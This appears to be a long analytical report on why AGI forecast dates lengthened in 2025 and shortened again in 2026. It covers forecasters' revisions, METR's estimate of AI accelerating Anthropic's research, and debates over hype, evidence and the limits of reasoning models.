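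The authors' own forecasts differed from both models' dates. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's was December 2028. In January 2026 he placed AC about a year and a half later than the new model did, but AGI about a year and a half earlier, because the model left out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy. These differences are partly why the published medians moved less than the model's coding dates.

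### How the press reported the change

In January 2026, many newspapers reported the new model as a retreat from a prediction of 2027. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the date for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as "backpedaling" and their 2027 prediction as too optimistic.

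According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers compared an old modal year with new medians and also attributed the new dates to the wrong person. The model's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default, and journalists took them for Kokotajlo's. Comparing 2027 with 2034 suggested a delay of seven years, but Kokotajlo's own AGI median had moved by about two and a half years since the scenario came out.

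The authors had added a note to the scenario in November 2025 to try to prevent the misunderstanding. The Irish Examiner even quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". After the articles appeared, the group changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. It also conceded that the mistake was easy to make because it had not displayed its old medians or its new modal year prominently.

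### The return to earlier dates

The group's dates began to move earlier while the press was still describing a delay. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, brought both forecasters' dates for AC forward by between one and two years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them again in August.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's AC median |
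|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, undoing more than two-fifths of the lengthening in each series.

Most of the reasons for the April revision were new developments in AI. METR had improved its time horizon measurements, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The same month, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four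 measures of AI capability, which it attributed to reasoning models.

Kokotajlo made one other change that depended more on judgement. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, this brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his shift. Lifland and Jurkovic had also disagreed about the threshold in 2025, and METR's data are still not enough to settle the question.

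In August the group added methods that relied less on that threshold. The method it preferred used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group extrapolated uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2 and would be 20 at AC, and that uplift minus 1 would double every five months. Uplift minus 1 would then take 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, to rise from 1 to 19, which puts AC in May 2028.

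The evidence for those inputs was weak. METR's latest developer trial put uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low. Surveys of Anthropic staff suggested uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo placed his estimate between the two, partly in deference to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

The third method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for AC, which made him somewhat more confident. However, he had chosen the inputs for each, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results. A separate check was consistent with these dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress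 was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%.

The August dates are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. The group decided that its forecasts would now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Members had not been consistent about this before. Anyone who had allowed for such a slowdown would now give an earlier date, even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

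They also continued to disagree. Lifland's 80% range for AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. Brendan Halstead, who published a forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

On 10 November 2026, less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues published the forecast that returned the group to 2027. They all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AGI would arrive before 2028 were between 35% and 65%. Any author above 50% had a median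 of 2027 or earlier, and Kokotajlo's median in January 2025 had been 2027.

Their most important new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other compensation.

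METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The published estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. A chart reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows that score growing by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

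Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. The calculation from Anthropic's models alone may have understated their earlier scores, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take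 the 80% figure largely on trust. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. That put AI's contribution about five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI's share is still 80%, AI's contribution falls to about 1.3, which would have been much less surprising.

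The group used several methods to turn the estimate into a date for SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
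| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from the few simulated futures in which AI was already accelerating research this much, and in those futures AI usually also has better research taste than the model otherwise predicts. When the group also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. The model had just missed by a wide margin, and the group had not worked out why, so it is a doubtful guide to the exact month. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but they rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

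### How others read the estimate

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the group was right to react strongly. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each contributed half of the old growth and compute keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software contributed two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast.

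Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software. Cotra uses a range of two to three for software, which gives four to nine for labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's final guess is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally reported a factor of about twelve. The match is encouraging, but it can't confirm METR's estimate because the calculation starts from that estimate. At an overall acceleration of 1.4, the same reasoning requires a much smaller speed-up in labour.

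Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised mainly that others were surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its report on its model Claude Opus 5.5, and company researchers had been warning of short timelines for some time. He thought anyone who now revised their dates substantially had probably been wrong before. Greenblatt, whose view had helped lengthen Kokotajlo's timeline in August 2025, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

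Mowshowitz accepted that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace, but he thought the scores of unreleased models ruled this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum user who replotted METR's chart (dprkay, 2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data quite well. If so, Anthropic's progress has still accelerated, but part of the past year's gain came from a larger model and may not recur in 2027.

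## Three readings of the lengthening: hype corrected, evidence answered, or noise

Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in writing why they moved their dates, but most of the roughly 1,800 people on the Metaculus question did not, nor did most of the researchers and commentators who grew more cautious during 2025. The reasons for the general lengthening are therefore open to dispute. Some observers think that excitement over the reasoning models o1 and o3 had made forecast dates too early, and that the dates moved later as the excitement faded. Others think forecasters learned things about these models that would have led any careful person to change their forecast. The lengthening may also be noise, with imprecise guesses varying by a couple of years around a trend towards earlier dates.

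How readers should treat the next swing in forecasts depends on which explanation is right. Someone who thinks hype produced the early AGI dates forecast in 2025 should be wary of the sudden shortening of timelines in 2026. Someone who thinks forecasters were responding to evidence should follow them in both directions, and someone who thinks the changes were noise should ignore any change of this size.

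### The case that hype was corrected

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving work, became the best-known critic of early AGI dates through Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy saw "some over-prediction going on in the industry" and was responding to the slogan that 2025 would be the year of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He preferred "the decade of agents". He argued that a real agent would be like an employee or an intern, and that current ones could not do that job because they were not intelligent enough, used computers badly, and did not remember what people told them.

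Karpathy based his case on about 15 years of watching predictions succeed or fail. He thought researchers had tried to build complete agents too early several times. Around 2013, many of them began training systems on Atari games. At OpenAI, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, which he now thinks was far too early. The agent almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model, which supplies knowledge the earlier agent lacked. When Patel asked why the remaining problems should take ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy said this was an intuition: "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

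Fortune (2025) reported the stronger remark that the industry was "making too big of a jump". It also reported a technology executive's view that nothing would pop the AI bubble if this interview did not.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had made a harsher version of the argument in August. He wrote in *GPT-5* that even some people in the technology industry were realising that "AGI in 2027" had been marketing. He blamed Sam Altman for the disappointment with GPT-5, and thought people might have accepted another incremental improvement if Altman had not kept hinting at something far greater. Marcus told Fortune (2025) that the disappointment had "really woken a lot of people up".

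The White House official Sriram Krishnan also made this argument, calling the notion of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2025, *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*). MIT Technology Review titled a package of articles *Hype Correction*, its term for the resetting of expectations about AI. JL (2025), a blogger who reprinted one of the magazine's essays on the subject, described relief among technologists who had never expected reality to match the promises. JL expected AI to take time to produce benefits, as earlier technologies had.

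Most of these people spoke after the dates had moved, when it was easy to say that the earlier ones had been too early. Sceptics who committed themselves beforehand deserve more credit. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (2025), an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April, complained about a community whose members quoted ever smaller numbers to one another. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) found light support for its slower forecast in the events since April.

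The hype reading, however, requires that the loud promises moved the forecasts. Karpathy put his own timeline at about a decade and described it as five to ten times longer than those at a San Francisco AI party, which implies that the partygoers expected AGI in one to two years. Neither Kokotajlo's AGI median nor the Metaculus crowd's was that close at any point in 2025. Karpathy's decade ends in late 2035, about two years after the crowd's median at the time, June 2033. Marcus told the forecaster Peter Wildeford that he could nearly agree on 8 to 15 years, a range that begins in 2033. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ, but the best-known critics of hype had forecasts not far from the crowd's.

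Mowshowitz similarly objects that almost nobody had a median AGI date of 2025 or earlier, so forecasters could hardly have lengthened their timelines because GPT-5 was not AGI. Wiblin also thought that the hype of early 2025 slightly exceeded what people believed. A real correction in public excitement may therefore explain only part of a change in published medians.

Wiblin (2026) writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Karpathy reversed his view within two months and called agents "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". The reversal was less complete than that suggests, because in October he had also called the early agents extremely impressive and said he used them every day. Still, his case shows that a person who corrects other people's over-prediction can go too far the other way.

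### Gartner's hype cycle

The hype reading also requires an explanation of why excitement would go too far and then subside. The popular explanation is the hype cycle, the research firm Gartner's curve of how expectations of a new technology rise and fall in five phases. In the Innovation Trigger, a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, more people use the product, but there is still more hype than proof. The Trough of Disillusionment follows when early adopters report poor performance and low returns. On the Slope of Enlightenment, users work out what the technology is good for, and on the Plateau of Productivity it becomes ordinary.

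Autumn 2025 looks like the trough of Gartner's hype cycle, and Gartner's *3Q25 High Tech Roundup* (2025) described AI as accelerating deeper into it. But Fortune (2024) had reported in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, that Gartner placed generative AI past the peak and descending. The cycle has only one peak, so the whole period from o1 to GPT-5 is a single descent on it, although forecast AGI dates moved earlier and then later during that time. The cycle also describes what businesses expect to gain from a technology, and a manager can be disappointed by this year's chatbot and still expect AGI in 2031.

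Critics doubt that the hype cycle describes technology in general. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner spotted early and that then moved through the phases roughly as expected. More than 50 appeared in only one year. The Economist, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

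The phases of the hype cycle also have no fixed length or depth. Almost any loss of enthusiasm can be called a trough, so forecasters can't use the cycle to work out how far their dates should move or when they should stop moving.

### Overreaction as economists model it

*Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (2018), by the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, proposes a more exact theory of why lenders become too confident after good news and then lose confidence even when nothing bad has happened. It starts from a finding in psychology that people exaggerate whatever sets a group apart. Red hair is more common in Ireland than elsewhere, so people picture the Irish as red-haired, although most are not. Similarly, good news brings to mind the futures it has made more likely, so people give them too much weight.

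For a forecast, this becomes:

belief = rational belief + θ × latest surprise

The latest surprise is the amount by which the newest information changes the rational belief, and θ (theta) measures how much the forecaster overreacts to it. A forecaster with a θ of 0 is rational, while one with a θ of 0.8 moves by 1.8 times as much as the news warrants. Because the forecaster overreacts only to the latest surprise, the belief returns to the rational level once a period passes without further news.

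Here is an invented run with θ at 0.8, for the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2032.

| Period | News | Rational belief | Latest surprise | Actual belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | None | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Reasoning models impress | 50% | +10 points | 58% |
| Spring 2025 | None | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Summer 2025 | A mild disappointment | 47% | −3 points | 44.6% |
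| Autumn 2025 | None | 47% | 0 | 47% |

In spring the forecaster's probability falls by eight points although nothing bad has happened. In summer it falls by another 5.4 points, although the news justified a fall of only three. It then recovers by 2.4 points without any good news. From winter to summer the forecaster moves 13.4 points, while a rational forecaster would have moved three. If each year around 2032 holds about six points of probability, the forecaster's median moves later by roughly 27 months, compared with six for the rational forecaster. The 27 months are close to the Metaculus crowd's 28 only because of the numbers chosen, so the match is not evidence for the theory. The run shows that modestly disappointing news can come with a much longer timeline.

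Such a forecaster violates conservation of expected evidence, because anyone who knew θ could have predicted in winter that the 58% would fall on average.

Marcus credits GPT-5 with waking people up in August 2025, but the Metaculus median had already reached 2033 by July. That timing is awkward for his account but not for the economists' theory, in which forecasts drift back to later dates as excitement fades. If people had seen through marketing, as Marcus argues, the dates should then have stayed late. The economists' theory implies that they should have moved partway back toward earlier dates, because people overreact to bad news as well as good.

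The theory's weakness is that nobody can observe the rational belief. Anyone who decides afterwards how much each event should have mattered can fit the formula to almost any path of forecasts. Testing the theory requires either an independent measure of the news or enough revisions to show that moves in one direction tend to lead to moves in the other.

### The case that forecasters answered evidence

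In the episode from January 2026, Wiblin defends both swings as reasonable at the time. Reasoning models could suddenly do many things that the previous generation had failed badly at. People also had reason to expect the new skills to spread, because training models to follow instructions had earlier improved their answers to almost everything users asked. During 2025, forecasters learned that skill at mathematics and code had not spread to messier work, and that much of the improvement came from letting models compute for longer, which companies could not afford to keep multiplying. Careful forecasters who had expected fast progress to continue had to move their dates later.

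Some forecasters could point to a specific finding that lengthened their timelines. FutureSearch quotes Nikola Jurkovic, whose median forecast for AI that could automate over 95% of remote jobs moved from about three years away to about four. He attributed much of that change to a single research result from July 2025.

In *AI 2027*, the leading company devotes most of its resources to speeding up its own research. FutureSearch noted that six months after publication, OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as its video app Sora, and xAI and Meta were building chatbot companions. Only Anthropic was focusing heavily on coding agents for internal research. FutureSearch treated the overall pattern as a mild reason to expect a slower takeoff. Anthropic later proved an important exception, because the METR estimate that moved the AI Futures Project's forecast back to 2027 was about Anthropic.

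Evidence explains the lengthening only if the findings were new to forecasters, implied later dates, and caused forecasters to change their estimates. The last condition is the hardest to check, because someone whose mood has changed can usually find a credible result to cite, and public explanations rarely mention mood.

Wiblin admitted that he was not very confident in his technical case for later dates. He also doubted it because AI companies have always scaled up one method until the returns shrank and then found another. They did this with pretraining, then with human feedback that made models behave like helpful assistants, and then with reasoning, while overall progress stayed roughly steady.

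This doubt weakens the evidence reading more than he acknowledges. A forecaster who knew the history at the start of 2025 should already have expected the gains from reasoning to run out eventually and another method to follow. Learning that the gains were running out should have changed the forecast date only if it happened sooner than expected, or if the next method seemed further off than usual. Forecasters who had assumed the gains would continue did have to move their dates later, but they had to because that assumption was mistaken, which is close to what critics of hype say.

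Several items on Wiblin's list were also old worries. People had long known that models do not build up knowledge on the job as a new employee does, and that software engineering is only part of AI research. Wiblin says these concerns became more prominent in the second half of 2025. A year without visible progress on them is weak evidence for longer timelines, but the added attention is not evidence. The gap between impressive demonstrations and modest effects on most workplaces was a better reason to lengthen forecasts, because forecasters could observe it widening.

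Repairs to a forecasting model moved Lifland's dates a lot, but they do not fit neatly into any of the three readings. According to Wiblin, the AI Futures Project had left out the growing difficulty of finding further improvements to AI, and correcting this added one to two years to its forecast. A careful forecaster should respond to errors as well as to news, but the repairs explain little about why people who never used the model changed their forecasts.

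### The case for noise

No single writer champions the noise reading, but several hold parts of it. Wiblin describes "noisy swings in sentiment" while AI kept getting a bit more useful every month. Shortly after GPT-5's release, Mowshowitz warned against overreacting to any one development, especially to a few months of unimpressive progress. He quotes Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and thought GPT-5 was roughly on the existing trend: "Not much of an update."

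Mowshowitz also gave a date, 2031, but reluctantly, and he thought anyone could reasonably defend a median anywhere from 2028 to 2040. A forecaster that uncertain could answer 2031 one month and 2033 the next without having learned anything. Karpathy's estimate of a decade was an average of impressions and no more precise.

The numerical argument compares the lengthening with the forecasters' uncertainty. Longterm Wiki gives an interquartile range of 2026 to 2039, or about 13 years, for the Metaculus AGI question. *Broad timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AGI ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

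| Forecast | Lengthening | Width of the forecaster's own range | Lengthening as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, January 2025 to January 2026 | 2.3 years | 13 years (middle 50%) | 18% |
| Metaculus, February 2025 to January 2026 | 3.6 years | 13 years (middle 50%) | 28% |
| Kokotajlo, January 2025 to January 2026 | 3.5 years | over 23 years (middle 80%) | under 15% |

Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" summarizes Kokotajlo's distribution better than "four years" does. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He suspects that people who argue about timelines are often describing different parts of similar distributions. A plan that suited his distribution would usually still suit it after a shift of two or three years, though Ord does not call the 2025 lengthening noise.

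The comparison is useful for planners but is a poor test of noise, because uncertainty about an event is different from imprecision in the forecast. People's ages at death differ by decades, yet a two-year fall in a country's life expectancy would be alarming because the average normally moves slowly. The Metaculus lengthening was also larger than it looks beside the 13 years. If each year of lengthening lowers the probability by about five percentage points, the crowd's chance of AGI by July 2031 fell from 50% in January 2025 to about 38% a year later.

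A better test is how far the median would move by chance if different people happened to answer. Statisticians estimate the typical error of a median as

error ≈ 1 ÷ (2 × f × √n)

where n is the number of forecasters and f is the share of them whose own dates fall in any one year near the median. If f is 5%, as the crowd's overall distribution suggests, the results are as follows.

| Equally weighted forecasters | Typical error of one median | Typical difference between two separate groups |
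|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3 months | 4 months |
| 100 | 12 months | 17 months |
| 25 | 24 months | 34 months |

The choice of row matters because Metaculus weights recent forecasts more heavily, so the effective number of forecasters is below the official count. That number would have to be about 37 for chance alone to produce a typical difference of 28 months. Even this calculation overstates the role of chance, because many of the same people remained on the question, and their individual dates are probably less spread out than the crowd's combined distribution, which also includes each person's own uncertainty. Turnover could have shifted the forecast more if sceptics returned to the question while optimists left old forecasts in place.

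Tracking named people avoids the problem of turnover among forecasters. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) includes only people who had given at least two dated forecasts with some range of uncertainty. Among its individual forecasters, only Benjamin Todd moved his forecast earlier across 2025, while Kokotajlo, Lifland, Wildeford and others moved theirs later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

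The author had to estimate some of the ranges and treated somewhat different definitions of AGI as equivalent. The chart also shows Dario Amodei's forecast moving later, but Mowshowitz quotes Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, who at the end of August 2025 still thought powerful AI was on track to be buildable by the end of 2026. Even with a few doubtful entries, the agreement is hard to explain by independent random changes, which would have moved some forecasts earlier and others later. Something must have moved them together. If that was a shared mood rather than shared information, the noise reading differs little from the hype reading.

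A change in how people read a question could also shift many forecasts in the same direction. If more people began to notice the robotics condition in the Metaculus question in 2025, the median would have moved later even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. The question about weakly general AI has no such condition, and its median moved much less in 2026. This fits a change in how people read the harder question, but it also fits a real change of view about the step from college-level tests to broader competence. The Metaculus wording could not have affected Kokotajlo or Lifland, who used their own definition throughout.

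### What each reading predicts

| | Hype corrected | Evidence answered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the move | About as large as the earlier excess, or somewhat larger if disappointment also went too far | In proportion to the findings | No larger than the usual fluctuations of the same series |
| Timing | Begins when excitement fades, even without bad news; small disappointments cause large moves | Follows particular findings soon after people learn of them | Unrelated to news |
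| Spread across forecasters | The most excited move furthest, and long-standing sceptics hardly move | People who relied on the disproved assumption move, whatever their mood | Individuals move in both directions, and group medians shift with membership |
| 2026 | A partial return to earlier dates, even without good news | No set direction; dates move when new findings arrive | A return towards the long-run trend, with or without good news |

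Forecasts moved back toward earlier dates in 2026, which is consistent with all three readings. If the lengthening was a correction of hype, forecasts would swing back because disappointment overshoots, as excitement did. If it was noise, they would return to trend because random departures do not last. If it was a response to evidence, later evidence could have reversed it, since new measurements and stronger models came before many of the 2026 revisions. The timing of revisions is more informative. If forecasters changed their dates soon after relevant findings, noise is unlikely, and the remaining question is whether they changed them by more than the findings justified.

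## What the limits of reasoning models implied for the dates

Forecasters who lengthened their timelines in 2025 could cite plenty of new research on the limits of reasoning models. It covered how companies trained the models, how much the models cost to run, and how well they performed on puzzles and for working programmers. A forecaster could reason well from this research and still be wrong about 2026.

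### How companies train a reasoning model

A company begins with a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a scoring rule that gives an attempt 1 if its final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. For code, the program must pass a set of tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

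One common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt has an "advantage", which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.7 and each failure has an advantage of −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. This happens most often on the hardest problems, where the model has the most left to learn.

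The early gains were large and looked cheap to extend. According to the forum post *Scaling inference*, o3 scored 88% on GPQA, a set of science questions on which 70% represents PhD-level knowledge. It also scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average crowd worker scores 75%. At its maximum setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle, but the price of running models was falling about tenfold a year.

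Reinforcement learning also had room to grow. If it uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, a company can increase it 100-fold and only about double the total used for training. Another tenfold increase multiplies that total by 5.5. The trend from o1 to o3 therefore came from a period when scaling up reinforcement learning added unusually little to the total, and anyone who extended that trend could have worked this out at the time.

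### How little a right-or-wrong answer teaches

Wiblin's case for later dates relied heavily on Toby Ord. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information a model can gain per token in each stage of training. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has already read trillions of tokens can predict most of what comes next, so each new token gives it only about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a checkable problem gives at most one bit, right or wrong, however long the attempt was.

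| Kind of training | Tokens before the model learns anything | Information gained | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, early | 1 | at most 16 bits | 16 |
| Next-token prediction, later | 1 | about 3 bits | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000-token attempts | 10,000 | at most 1 bit | 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning, million-token attempts | 1,000,000 | at most 1 bit | 0.000001 |

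On these figures, the shorter attempts give 1/30,000 as much information per token as the later part of pretraining, and the longer ones give 1/3,000,000, which Ord rounds to about a millionth. The shorter length is well grounded, since DeepSeek's R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on competition mathematics problems. The longer one is Ord's guess at how much o3 wrote on METR tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. One bit per attempt is the maximum, reached when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average attempt yields 0.08 bits.

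Wiblin reported this as an estimate that reinforcement learning is a millionth as compute-efficient as pretraining, which is a stronger claim than Ord's. Ord had calculated the maximum information available, and warned that it might matter much less than it seemed. Models may not absorb all of that information, and companies can give partial credit. Information also varies in value, since the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth little, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful.

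The ratio therefore gave a reason to expect slower progress, but no date. If tasks become ten times longer and are still graded only as right or wrong at the end, each token yields a tenth as much information. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who worried that a model trained on month-long tasks would learn only one bit from each.

This hadn't become a bottleneck on software tasks by late 2026, though it was reasonable to expect that it would. METR's time horizon grew from about two hours to about a work week, and its doubling time fell to 3.6 months. Companies may have found richer signals, or one bit about success may be far more useful than a bit of ordinary text. The essay may have helped keep forecasts late, but it didn't make them late, because the Metaculus median had already been at 2033 for months when the essay came out in October 2025.

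### Longer thinking and its price

A reasoning model can improve because it reasons better or because it reasons for longer. In another essay from October 2025, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two. He compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the length of its answers and read off its score at the base model's answer length. Any improvement over the base model at that length came from better reasoning, and the rest came from writing more.

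| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from greater length | Share from greater length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Wiblin's summary that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from thinking time fits the two mathematics benchmarks but not quite the science one. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested that thinking time accounted for about half of the improvement. They compared the base model with the reasoning model when its thinking was switched off, but the reasoning model still wrote about twice as much. Ord's figures come from one company's models, and he thought his straight trend line made the 92% figure too high.

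The source of the gain matters because a company pays for training once but pays for thinking on every use. On MATH, the longer answers were up to 30 times as long and so cost up to 30 times as much. Wiblin argued that companies could afford to go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world doesn't have enough chips for ten or a hundred minutes on ordinary questions. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human engineer.

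More training was a poor substitute for more thinking. Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more thinking takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The estimate rests largely on OpenAI's launch chart for o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

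By a rough calculation, Ord's argument might have moved a forecaster's date about 15 months later, even if the forecaster didn't expect progress to stop. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025 expected the time horizon to double every 4.5 months, the starting rate in the original *AI 2027* model. Going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to a work month of 167 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or 28 months at that rate. If Ord's argument persuaded the forecaster to return to the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the same growth would take 43 months.

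Two replies weaken this inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer answers, but finds that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold price increase disappears in one and a half to two years. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

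Epoch AI also doubted the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, and better training methods can change the slope. In one study, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO as computing power increased, although the study was done at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

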